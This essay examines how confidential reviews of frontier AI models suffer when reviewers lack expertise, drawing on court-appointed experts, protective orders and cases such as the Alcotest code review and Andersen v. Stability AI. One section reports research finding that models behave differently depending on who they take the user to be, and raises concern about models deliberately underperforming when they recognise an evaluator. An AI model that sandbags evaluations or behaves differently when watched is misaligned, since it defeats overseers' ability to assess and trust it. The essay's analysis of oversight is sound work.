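# Confidential review of frontier AI when the reviewer lacks the expertise to evaluate

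## Reviewing secret material that the reviewer cannot fully judge

In a confidential review, a limited set of people examine non-public evidence and may report their conclusions but not everything they saw. Financial auditors work this way when they read a company's books, and so do judges who look at trade secrets in private. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now show some of their evidence to outsiders on similar terms. They have reasons not to publish it, since a detailed record of what a model can do in biology or hacking could help an attacker, and training methods are valuable to competitors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and add that interpreting them takes expertise. Few people are allowed to see such material, and often none of them can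 judge all of it.

A confidential review can suffer from an access gap, where the developer withholds evidence the reviewer could judge, or an expertise gap, where the reviewer sees the evidence but cannot judge it well. More documents will narrow an access gap but may do nothing for an expertise gap. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in the September 2026 article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

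Suppose a developer states under seal that its new model is below a danger threshold, meaning that the model could not give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. To support this claim, it gives the reviewer 400 pages of reports, the test code and the logs of the test runs. The reviewer is honest and careful, and knows some machine learning but little biology.

### Five steps of a review

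The reviewer has to obtain the evidence, understand it, notice what is missing, test it, and report. Lack of expertise harms each of these steps in a different way.

To obtain evidence, a reviewer has to know what to ask for. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews among the things an auditor may need. In the invented case, the developer chose the 400 pages. An experienced tester would ask for results from a version of the model without its training to refuse dangerous requests, because a model that refuses to answer can look as if it doesn't know the answer. A reviewer who has never heard of such a version will not request it, so the reviewer's lack of expertise also limits their access to evidence, even though the developer has refused nothing.

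Suppose one report lists scores of 41 percent for the model and 52 percent for human specialists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The reviewer can understand these scores, but whether they are reassuring depends on how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's ability, how many attempts they allowed, and whether the questions resemble the parts of the real task that amateurs fail at. Judging the first two requires someone who has run such tests, and the third requires a biologist.

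Missing evidence is harder still to detect, because an omission leaves no trace in the material under review. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. A reviewer with confidential access is better able to find out, but only with a clear idea of what a complete set of tests would contain. Testers can measure this ability by giving reviewers material with planted flaws.

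The fourth step is to test the claim. Almost anyone can rerun the developer's code, but this only confirms the calculation and reveals little about whether the test was well designed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria, which a reviewer can do only if they see how the existing ones might mislead. Independent tests also cost money, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from rising computing costs and the pace of development.

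The reviewer's last task is to report the findings. Brundage and colleagues ask for audit findings that come with explicit assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. This is good advice, but a reviewer who does not know what a conclusion depends on cannot specify when it should expire. Such a reviewer will be tempted to borrow the developer's wording or to write something too vague to be wrong.

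### Why secrecy makes mistakes last longer

Reviewers of published work also lack expertise, and journals print plenty of errors. But any reader of a published paper can spot a mistake and say so, while only people with access to the evidence can do that in a confidential review.

If each reader has a probability *p* of noticing a particular flaw, and readers work independently, the chance that at least one of *n* readers notices it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a subtle flaw that one reader in a hundred would catch, three reviewers have about a 3 percent chance of finding it, while five hundred readers have a better than 99 percent chance. The second figure overstates the benefit of publication, because real readers are not independent and most published documents never attract five hundred attentive ones. Even so, a small group has to be much more skilled than the average reader to make up for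 its size, and reviewers who lack the relevant expertise may not be.

Secrecy also does harm more slowly. Reviewers can learn what to look for from earlier corrections in the open literature, but when corrections are sealed, only the people who took part in the review can learn from them.

### What a non-expert can go on

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice who cannot assess a field's claims directly can justifiably trust one expert over another. This problem arises twice in confidential review, because the reviewer is partly a novice compared with the developer's scientists, and the official or citizen who reads the verdict is a novice compared with the reviewer.

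Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that rival experts put forward for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from further experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by people who can rate them, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

Secrecy badly weakens the first of these, watching experts argue. Most premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still watch the exchange. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the one who answers knows more. Goldman is wary of also trusting the quicker or smoother speaker, since a well-coached witness can be both. A sealed file usually holds only one side of the argument, so nobody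 rebuts the 400 pages unless the reviewer does, and the public doesn't hear any argument.

The second kind suffers in a less obvious way, which Goldman shows with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the model is below the threshold, and let X be a reviewer who accepts it. How far X's acceptance should raise anyone's confidence in H depends on the ratio

P(X accepts H | H is true) ÷ P(X accepts H | H is false).

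If a second reviewer, Y, also accepts H, the ratio grows by the factor

P(Y accepts H | X accepts it and H is true) ÷ P(Y accepts H | X accepts it and H is false).

Suppose X accepts true claims 90 percent of the time and false ones 30 percent of the time. X is then three times as likely to accept H if it is true as if it is false, so someone who began at even odds should be 75 percent confident in H after X accepts it. If Y has the same rates, judges independently and also accepts H, the combined ratio is 9 and confidence rises to 90 percent. But if Y goes along with X 80 percent of the time whether H is true or false, Y's agreement multiplies the ratio by 1 and so adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

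Reviewers bound by confidentiality read the same developer-supplied file and often hear the same briefing, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than their number suggests. Goldman allows that a second person can still add evidence by going through the first person's reasons and looking for objections the first had not considered. That takes skill, so an expertise gap weakens this kind of evidence even when the developer admits more people. Outside experts' agreement would be more independent, but they have not seen the file.

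Secrecy interferes less with judging a reviewer's credentials and interests, because degrees, past posts and sources of pay can be public even when the evidence is not. The source of pay matters. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. In AI, the information is often harder to get than it should be. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

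Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best source. Only an astronomer can now assess a prediction that a solar eclipse will occur on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the right town can check it when the day comes. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, and a novice can establish this without becoming an astronomer. A confidential verdict can seldom be checked this way. If the reviewer says that the model is below the threshold and no attack follows, the verdict may have been right, or it may have been wrong and nobody tried an attack. Outsiders who do not know what earlier verdicts were based on have no track record to check.

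Scott Brewer, a philosopher of law, was more pessimistic than Goldman. His 1998 article examines how judges choose between scientific witnesses. *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (Faigman) observes that the US Supreme Court has increasingly given judges this task. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) sets out Brewer's reasoning. It is hopeless for a non-expert judge to second-guess the science directly. The judge can look for breaches of general rationality, such as self-contradiction, but few errors are that plain. Demeanour has no particular connection with truth. Credentials raise the question of who certifies the certifiers, and opposing experts often have equally good ones. Brewer concludes that when the experts are sincere and about equally well credentialed, the judge will on average do no better than a coin toss, and that a verdict reached this way lacks legitimacy even when it is correct.

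That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because Brewer's four methods leave out track records, which sometimes do settle the matter. But track records are the hardest evidence for a sealed review to supply, so his pessimism fits sealed review better than the open courtroom he had in mind. His remedy was for the same person to have both legal authority and scientific competence. Dillon objects that no individual can be competent in every science that comes before a court, and would instead have the court as an institution hold the expertise, through a staff of scientists.

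### A service whose quality the buyer cannot see

Economists have studied the same difficulty in markets. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of a credence good in 1973, with repair services as a typical example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines it as a good where the seller knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer needs. For example, a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) describes but does not adopt another definition, which covers goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, such as tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. The buyer of such a good knows what to ask for but observes neither what was delivered nor the benefit from it.

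The public wants a thorough examination, but a confidential review gives it only a short statement that one took place. The danger is what Dulleck and Kerschbamer call undertreatment, where an expert provides a simple service for a problem that required a sophisticated one. They find that markets can keep experts honest if, among other conditions, either the customer can verify what the expert did or a liability rule protects the customer from inadequate work. People advise drivers to ask the mechanic for the old part, for example, as evidence of the repair. A confidential reviewer cannot show the public comparable evidence, and liability is hard to enforce when an inadequate review may never come to light.

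Financial audit is a partial exception, because when a company restates its accounts, the public learns that the earlier figures were wrong. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, a study of US audits by the four largest accounting firms, uses restatements to examine the value of specialist knowledge. Companies were less likely to restate if their audit partner specialised in their industry, but only when the audit was difficult. Specialists charged more than non-specialists even for simple audits. This evidence is correlational, and accounts are not AI models, but it suggests that a generalist may be good enough for the routine parts of a file and fall short on the parts that matter most. AI safety has no regular equivalent of a restatement to show which reviews were bad.

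### What frontier models add

Developers replace or modify their models within months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If a reviewer needs two months to learn the subject, the model may be out of use by the time they understand it.

The work also spans many specialties. The invented file would need at least a biologist, someone who designs model tests, a statistician and a security engineer. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that nobody can audit a role without one. This may be too strict, since checking work can take less skill than doing it, but one reviewer is plainly not enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontractors and consortia when one organisation lacks the range of expertise.

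A third complication, with few parallels in older kinds of review, is that the model's behaviour may depend on who it takes the user to be. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented Anthropic's Claude models with 280 user identities. These were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 fictitious people with the same affiliations, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity. The models predicted their own conduct in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances on hard questions, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests.

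Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was on average 1.4 percentage points lower with the well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, it was 5 points lower, and Claude treated her borderline requests as suspicious less often. The researchers then tested her identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

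These effects are small, and the average rate of outright refusal was similar for famous AI figures and ordinary users. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tested, but they worry that the same ability could lead a model, for example, to underperform on purpose when it recognises an evaluator. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in 30 percent of cases. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 percent of cases, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still did so in 63 percent.

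For the reviewer with the 400 pages, the logs may therefore record how the model behaves towards the developer's own testers, and the model's reasoning may not reveal whether it behaves differently towards other people. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples of use do not let anyone anticipate a new problem. A reviewer could at least repeat the tests under several identities, but would need a working copy of the model and someone who knows how to disguise a test.

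## Appointing a neutral expert: special masters, technical advisers and technical committees

Courts faced the reviewer's problem long before AI developers did. In 1901 Learned Hand, a young American lawyer who later became a famous judge, pointed out that trials call experts because jurors do not understand the subject, then ask those jurors to choose between the experts. Saks (2023) calls this the expert dilemma, and thinks that relying on a witness's credibility instead is "more of an illusion than a solution". Hand proposed a neutral expert, or a board of them, whom neither side had hired. The expert would tell the jury which general scientific propositions applied to the case, and the jury would still decide the facts.

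The case for adding such a person to a confidential review is strong. One more reader barely increases the number of people who know the secret, and a reader who knows the subject can supply what the reviewer of the 400 pages most lacked, an idea of what to ask for. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), a study for the research agency of the US federal courts, describes a lawsuit over a planned school for children with multiple handicaps. The plaintiffs said the site lay on an earthquake fault, and outstanding experts on the two sides contradicted each other. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their case, but he thought this unfair because the defendants had refused to allow the kind of testing that might have proved it. He appointed his own expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed construction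 to proceed.

In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, Sidak (2013) adds that a cautious judge may admit doubtful expert testimony and wait for cross-examination to expose its errors. He agrees with judges Stephen Breyer and Richard Posner that a neutral expert can help the judge assess the testimony earlier. The argument is stronger for a sealed review, which may have no cross-examination.

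### Three ways for a judge to get help

A special master is a person a court appoints to manage or decide part of a case and report back to the judge. *Rule 53. Masters*, in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lets a US federal court appoint one with the parties' consent, or without it in some circumstances, such as when a trial without a jury involves an exceptional condition. The Australian Law Reform Commission (2011) notes that in the US the court's order must state the master's duties, which private conversations are allowed, and the terms of pay. The master is paid by the parties or from a fund the court controls.

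The parties argue before the master and can object to the master's report, but they do not normally cross-examine the master. Under *28 USC Appendix Rule 53*, as published by OpenJurist, the judge must then decide afresh any factual finding a party objects to, unless the parties have agreed to a weaker review and the court approves. According to a paper from the Colorado Judicial Branch, the rule's drafters chose fresh review to avoid a constitutional dispute about sending a case to a master against a party's wishes.

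A court-appointed expert is a witness whose opinion is only evidence, so the judge or jury still has to decide every issue. Under *Rule 706* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as reproduced by Justia, the judge may ask the parties for nominations but can choose anyone who is willing to serve. The expert must report their findings to the parties, and any party may question the expert before the trial and cross-examine them during it. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares that the judge sets. The parties may also call their own experts.

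A technical adviser explains technical matters to the judge in private and does not testify. *Reilly v. United States*, a 1988 case, concerned a girl injured at birth, and the trial court wanted help calculating the earnings she would lose. The court sought approval from the courts' administrative office and the chief judge of the appeals court, then telephoned Dr Feldman of Brown University about joining the judicial staff. Before the court had named the child, Feldman asked whether she was Heather Reilly, which suggests that a neutral expert in a small field may already have heard of the case.

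The appeals court upheld the use of such advisers in unusually difficult cases. Because advisers give no evidence, the parties have no right to cross-examine them, and the public normally pays them, as it pays the judge's clerks. The judge is supposed to decide every question personally, but nobody outside the judge's office can tell how much of the reasoning came from the adviser.

Because none of these devices has its own method of protecting secrets, the judge usually adds a protective order, which says who may see confidential material and how they may handle it, and may seal all or part of a report. Using an adviser exposes the material to the fewest people, since nothing has to leave the judge's office, but this also makes the adviser's mistakes the hardest to correct. An expert appointed under Rule 706 has to share findings with the parties, which exposes more but gives more people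 a chance to notice an error.

### Why judges seldom appoint anyone

Cecil and Willging sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86, a fifth, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and about half of those had done so only once. The researchers estimated 225 appointments in total, although experts very often disagreed in the judges' courtrooms.

Of the judges who answered a question about the value of neutral experts, 87 percent thought that one could help in at least some cases. Some judges had badly needed one. One recalled being "in almost total ignorance" in a dispute about computer software.

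When Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 said they saw an appointment as an extraordinary step, and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system, in which each side presents its own evidence and attacks the other's. Judges also had trouble finding a suitable expert or paying for one, especially when one party was poor. Some noticed too late that they needed help, and others did not know the procedure well.

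The two most common reasons for not appointing an expert carry little weight in a confidential review of a frontier model, because such reviews routinely need technical help and often involve no adversary. The practical obstacles remain. Judges who did appoint an expert reported little difficulty finding one, largely because they used personal and professional contacts. But a reviewer who knows little biology probably knows few biologists, and the people best able to suggest some may work for the developer.

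The threat of appointing a neutral expert can itself influence the parties. About a third of the judges who had appointed an expert only once had used the threat of an appointment to encourage a settlement, and some found that the parties' experts then took less extreme positions. A developer might likewise word its safety claims more carefully if it knew the reviewer could call in a specialist.

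### The secret code of a breath-testing machine

The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) gives a full account of a neutral non-expert dealing with secret technical evidence. Twenty defendants in drunk-driving cases challenged the Alcotest, a machine that estimates blood alcohol from breath. The court appointed a retired appeals judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master under state procedure.

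Draeger, the manufacturer, treated the machine's source code as a trade secret. King proposed a protective order and invited the company to join the case, but it declined to join and would not show the code on any terms. King therefore had to rely on black-box testing, which meant giving the machine samples of known alcohol content and checking its readings. He held four months of hearings, with eleven witnesses for the State and two experts for the defendants. In February 2007 he reported that the machine was generally reliable but needed changes.

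Draeger then decided to join the case after all. In a 2007 order in *State v. Chun*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the matter back to King to consider an analysis of the code by an independent software firm. King was to choose the firm if the two sides could not agree on one. They could not, and King told the court that he was not well equipped to choose, which suggests that someone who lacks the expertise to evaluate a program may also be unable to select a qualified evaluator.

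The court let each side hire its own firm. The two reports reached different conclusions, so King heard ten more days of testimony. The defendants' expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, while Draeger and the State answered that most were matters of style. According to a summary on the forum Slashdot, which seems to relay the defence's account, Draeger's own firm agreed that the code was poorly written. If so, the firms disagreed more about whether the defects could change a reading than about the quality of the code.

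A court can deal with that question more easily, and the judges asked it about each alleged fault. The most serious one arose when a driver's first two breath samples differed too much and the machine took a third. The machine measured each sample twice, so it then had six readings and was supposed to report the lowest acceptable one. But the program had set aside memory for only four. Storing the rest corrupted one reading, and if that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead. Draeger's own expert identified this error, a buffer overflow, and Draeger's programmer admitted causing it. As many as 5 percent of drivers might ordinarily need a third sample. The State had doubled the difference that the machine would tolerate between the first two, which made third samples rarer and so hid much of the problem.

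Draeger had also disabled a feature that would shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. The court wanted the feature restored, but found no credible evidence that disabling it had ever caused a false result.

Both software firms also missed a formula that the programmer mentioned near the end of his testimony. It compensated for ageing fuel cells, which give low readings. When the machine detected such ageing, the formula raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the difference between that reading and the machine's infrared measurement. The court accepted the science behind the formula, although it undercut Draeger's advertising, which had promised two independent measurements. The episode supports Chiodo's view that auditors need access to people, since two firms with the entire program failed to recognise a feature that its programmer could describe.

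The court held the machine reliable on certain conditions. The State had to correct the overflow, recalculate the result in every pending case with three samples, and recalibrate the machines twice a year instead of once. From then on only Draeger could alter the software, and the public had to receive detailed notice of any change. The code went to the software firms and was not made public, but the judgment, which anyone can read, describes what was wrong with it.

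The judges were confident that the review had revealed the program's errors. Ten years later, in a case that the New Jersey Courts summarise, they accepted another special master's finding that a missing calibration step had undermined the machine's reliability. The step was a temperature check with a thermometer traceable to national standards. Reviewers would not have found this failure by reading the code, because it lay in how people maintained the machines. A review of an AI model's code or weights has the same limit if the danger comes partly from how people deploy the model.

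New Jersey's attempt to repeat the exercise failed for lack of money. In 2023 the Supreme Court appointed another judge to examine the Alcotest's successor and took up the case of one defendant, Colleen Cunningham. She asked the State to pay her experts, and the appointed judge agreed, but the Supreme Court overruled him. After two more years of motions, she withdrew. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025) reports that the court rejected a suggestion that it provide and fund the experts itself, dismissed the case without deciding whether the new machine was reliable, and allowed prosecutions based on it to resume.

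### Standing committees with access to code

King's work ended when he delivered his report, but a court that orders a company to change its conduct may need technical help for years. US courts have twice set up committees to provide it in large antitrust cases.

The 2002 judgment in United States v. Microsoft created a Technical Committee of three software experts. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, which could interview Microsoft's staff and inspect its source code under a confidentiality agreement. The judgment barred the use of the committee's findings as evidence in an enforcement hearing, so the government had to prove any violation the experts found by other means.

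The 2025 judgment against Google over its search monopoly uses a larger version of the same design, a committee that, among other duties, helps ensure that Google shares search data with competitors. BestMediaInfo's *Judge Mehta imposes new limits on Google's conduct in U.S. antitrust case* lists AI, software engineering, economics and data privacy among the required fields of expertise, and members must have no conflicts of interest. According to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026), Judge Amit Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026. PYMNTS reported that the Justice Department had proposed Tammy Savage, a group of states had proposed Gerry Campbell, and Google had proposed John Abowd. Google wanted the members to work part time, for pay similar to that of expert witnesses.

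Progress after that was slow. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) shows that the committee's members could not start until 30 March, once they had signed agreements on services, confidentiality and indemnity. On 4 May, the agreement covering source code and algorithms was still a draft, and Google had not yet named an employee for the committee to interview about data security, as the committee had asked a month earlier. This account comes from Google's opponents, but the judge had expected setup to take one year of the committee's six-year term. Google pays the committee's costs, while the plaintiffs approve its annual budget and choice of staff.

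Judge Mehta later approved the two remaining members, Yale professor Dirk Bergemann and technology executive CJ Saretto (Courthouse News, *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*). By late June 2026 the parties were arguing over what Google could learn about the committee's work. May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that the judge thought Google deserved more information. Both sides have also appealed against the judgment, according to LegalTech Monitor's *Google, DOJ appeal remedies decision as US judge hires technical committee* (2026).

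If a committee spends its first ten weeks negotiating contracts and still has no agreement on code five weeks later, the developer could easily have replaced the AI model by the time the committee delivers its opinion. To avoid this, the developer would have to agree terms with a standing committee before it had a particular model to submit.

### Will the judge simply defer?

A judge who needs an expert's help to understand the evidence may be unable to tell whether that help is good. The drafters of Rule 706 worried that court-appointed experts would acquire "an aura of infallibility to which they are not entitled" (quoted in *Understanding Evidence*, *§ 24.07 Court-Appointed Experts*). Cecil and Willging found that an appointed expert's testimony or report strongly influenced the outcome. The judge wants that influence when the expert is right, but it also means that a single mistake by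 the expert can decide the case.

The usual reply is that the expert must put findings in writing, the parties can comment on them, and the judge must review the disputed points afresh. In *Chun* the judges used a weaker test than fresh review, accepting King's factual findings if substantial credible evidence supported them. They still rejected his recommendation that the machines have a breath-temperature sensor, because the evidence that temperature distorted the results was thin. They also thought his proposal for public notice of software changes did not go far enough. So a non-expert court can disagree with a neutral reviewer, at least when it can see the evidence for each recommendation.

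This reply depends on someone objecting. Under Rule 53 the judge re-decides the factual findings that a party disputes, and in *Chun* the defendants had both a reason to dispute King's findings and a software firm to help them. In a confidential review of an AI model, the developer may be the only party that reads the neutral expert's draft. It will object to mistakes that make its model look dangerous but has no reason to point out those that make it look safe, so its comments could make the final report less accurate than the draft. For the safeguard to work, someone with the opposite interest and enough skill to find the mistakes must also see the draft.

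The reply is weakest for technical advisers, who need not write findings. The appeals court in *Reilly* recommended that the judge tell the parties in advance who the adviser would be, give the adviser a written job description, and have the adviser swear afterwards to having followed it. These measures can stop an adviser from taking over the judge's role, but they do not reveal bad advice.

### A biologist for the 400 pages

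For the invented file, the reviewer should first appoint a biologist with laboratory experience. Since the reviewer cannot rank biologists, the Microsoft method of selection would help. The developer could nominate one candidate and a public health agency another, and those two could choose a third to do the work. All three should disclose any money they have received from AI developers. To avoid what happened in the Cunningham case, the developer could pay the full cost into a fund before the review begins.

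The work could then follow Hand's division of labour. The biologist would supply the general proposition, which is where amateurs fail in making a biological weapon, and the reviewer would apply it to the file. Suppose the troubleshooting test, on which the model scored 41 percent and the specialists 52, has 100 questions, and the biologist judges that only 20 of them concern the steps at which amateurs fail. The reviewer could not have selected those 20, but can count the correct answers in the logs without knowing any biology, and finds that the model got 13 right while the specialists averaged 11. The model therefore did better than the specialists on the questions that matter most, although the developer's overall figure showed it doing worse.

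The result now depends on the biologist's selection. To guard against bias, the biologist should make it before seeing any scores and give written reasons for each choice. A second biologist could sort the same questions separately, although two people with the same training may make the same mistakes. The developer would comment on the draft, as would someone assigned to argue that the model is over the threshold.

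The biologist would also need the power to ask for new tests, starting with tests of the version of the model without refusal training. When Draeger withheld its code, King concluded that he was entitled to count the refusal against the machine. The biologist should have the same right if the developer withholds that version. The final report could state that the model outperformed specialists on the critical steps without naming the steps, much as the *Chun* judgment described faults in a program the public never saw.

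## Admitting the other side's experts under a protective order

In a lawsuit, each side hires its own experts, a protective order lets them examine the other side's secrets, and the judge hears what they found. This gives the job of catching mistakes to an opposing party with a reason to correct them, whereas a developer has no reason to correct a reviewer's mistakes that favour it.

An expert for the other side has every reason to keep looking for flaws even after a careful search finds none, at which point a neutral expert would have done the job. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, describes such a search of FST, a program for interpreting mixed DNA samples. New York City's medical examiner developed FST and used it in thousands of prosecutions, and it had been through several validation studies before a federal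 judge ordered the release of its source code. The search found that, under certain conditions, the program silently left some locations in the DNA out of its calculation, and the New Jersey judges concluded that it had overestimated the likelihood of guilt. The programmers may have added this step after a validation study, in which case the study could not have caught it. The medical examiner stopped using the program.

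An opposing expert also reduces what the reviewer has to understand. Suppose a critic of the 400 pages objects that the developer's testers gave the model only one attempt at each question, and the developer replies that more attempts would make no difference. The critic reruns the test with ten attempts, and the score rises from 41 percent to 58 percent. The reviewer would never have thought of this objection but can see that the developer's answer was wrong. The reviewer thus regains some of the evidence that Goldman hoped a novice could get from watching experts argue. Hand's dilemma returns only where the experts disagree and no test can settle their disagreement.

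### How a protective order works

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which hears some of the world's largest patent cases, has a model order that parties can adapt, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. The side that hands over a document chooses its confidentiality label. Documents labeled "Confidential" may go to the other side's lawyers and experts, and to any of its officers and employees who need them for the case.

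The label "Highly confidential – attorneys' eyes only" is for material whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm. Despite its name, it lets approved experts see the material, along with outside lawyers and the court. The other side's officers and ordinary employees may not see it, but the parties can agree to admit in-house lawyers who have no part in competitive decisions. An optional label for source code excludes those lawyers too. Under any label, recipients may use the material only for the lawsuit and must keep it secret even after the lawsuit ends.

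A party might mark everything with the highest label, so the model order forbids labelling in bulk and lets anyone challenge a label. If the two sides cannot agree, the side that applied the label has to ask the judge to keep it, usually within three weeks of the challenge, or the label lapses. That side also has to persuade the judge that the label is justified. A confidential review of an AI model could use the same rules, since otherwise the developer alone decides what is secret.

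Before showing highly confidential material to an expert, a party must give the other side the expert's name, CV and employer. It must also list everyone who has paid or funded the expert for work in the field over the past five years, and every case in which the expert testified during that time. The other side has 14 days to object in writing, with reasons, and the two sides then have a week to resolve the objection. If they can't, the party that wants the expert can go to the judge, but the objector must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for disclosure.

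Source code stays in a secured room, on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or to other machines. Reviewers may not copy it to any device, and the owner may watch them only to make sure they don't. They can ask for paper copies of limited portions for a report or a hearing, and must keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code. In *Haptix Solutions LLC v. Microsoft Corporation*, Magistrate Judge John Early approved a version with specific limits. Reviewers may print up to 150 pages, with no more than 15 pages of continuous code. They must leave phones and laptops outside, take notes in bound notebooks, and give five business days' notice of a first visit.

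They also need the owner's written agreement before they compile or install any program. This restriction would most hinder a review of an AI model, because nobody can learn what a large model will do by reading its code. The critic in the example above had to run the model ten times on each question.

### Why competitors stay out

The model order does not count anyone as an expert who is, was or expects to become an employee of a party or of a party's competitor. Courts worked out much of the reasoning for such rules in disputes about lawyers. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec Corp* (Tang, 1992), Brown Bag accused Symantec of copying its outlining program. Brown Bag's outside lawyers withdrew, and its new in-house lawyer wanted to read Symantec's source code and development plans. A magistrate refused, but allowed Brown Bag to hire an independent consultant to read the documents and advise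 on their relevance. The lawyer could then ask the court for particular items.

The appeals court upheld this arrangement. It held that a judge must weigh the risk that secrets will leak by accident against the harm that secrecy does to the other side's case. The decision depends largely on whether the person seeking access takes part in "competitive decisionmaking", which means advising on matters such as price or design in light of similar information about a competitor.

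The rule can exclude people without assuming that they are dishonest. In a 2009 order in *MMCA Group Ltd. v. Hewlett-Packard Company et al*, Magistrate Judge Edward Chen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California admitted three in-house Hewlett-Packard lawyers who handled only litigation. He refused the president of PICA, a direct competitor of the company whose secrets were at stake. The president was also PICA's general counsel and edited its proposals to clients. Chen thought he would find it difficult to disregard the secret information while editing those proposals.

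If a confidential review copied the model order's definition, it would exclude anyone who had ever worked for a rival AI developer. That would rule out many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, because they learned to do it at a rival developer.

### The researcher who builds tools against image generators

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists are suing companies over image generators trained on pictures from the web. The artists wanted Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, to examine the companies' most secret material, including source code. Zhao leads a project that makes tools to protect artists. One tool, Glaze, subtly changes a picture so that a model cannot accurately mimic the artist's style. Another, Nightshade, alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them makes mistakes, such as drawing a leather purse when someone asks for a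 cow. The companies objected that Zhao could use what he learned to harm their products.

The artists replied that Zhao relied on research grants and did not compete with anyone for customers. They argued that he could not learn from code or training data whether the companies had found a defence against Nightshade. He had essentially finished both tools, and he promised to use the secrets only in the lawsuit. In *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*, their lawyers Stein, Pritt and colleagues (2025) added that he had studied how image models memorise and reproduce training pictures, which was central to the case. They wrote that few independent experts of his calibre remained because technology companies had hired many of the leading researchers. Parties suing Anthropic and OpenAI had already named him as an expert "without issue".

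Magistrate judge Lisa Cisneros ruled for the companies in July 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025). She found that Zhao was "in functional competition" with them because his tools made models like theirs less reliable. She believed his statement that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially complete, but he had not agreed to stop developing other tools of this kind during the lawsuit, a choice she called wholly legitimate. She was concerned that the companies' secrets would mix with his other knowledge and influence his later work, and a promise could not prevent that. She did not suggest that he would misuse the secrets on purpose.

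After finding a risk, Cisneros asked whether Zhao had knowledge that no other expert could supply. She accepted that the pool of independent experts was small, but hundreds of people had written papers on image generation. In a similar case against Google, the court had just accepted Emily Wenger, a former student of Zhao's, despite Google's objections.

The artists asked Judge William Orrick to overturn the ruling. The companies answered that Zhao had co-authored a paper on a new data-poisoning tool, Hemlock, while the dispute was pending, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Stability AI defendants oppose Andersen's attempt to reverse ruling* (2025). This supports Cisneros's expectation that his work would continue, but not that secrets would end up in it. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Orrick upheld her decision.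 None of the cases the parties cited involved an expert who sold nothing in the market but whose research could disrupt a party's products, and Orrick accepted that the ruling "expands" the idea of a competitor. Zhao may still testify, but without seeing the secret material.

The ruling is reasonable for a lawsuit in which the artists can find another good expert, but it would be a bad precedent for AI safety. People learn to judge whether a model's safeguards work largely by breaking safeguards, and that experience makes them functional competitors in Cisneros's sense. Under her test, a court also considers whether anyone else is qualified, but not how much worse the substitute would be. A developer facing ten such researchers could object to each one on the grounds that the other nine are available.

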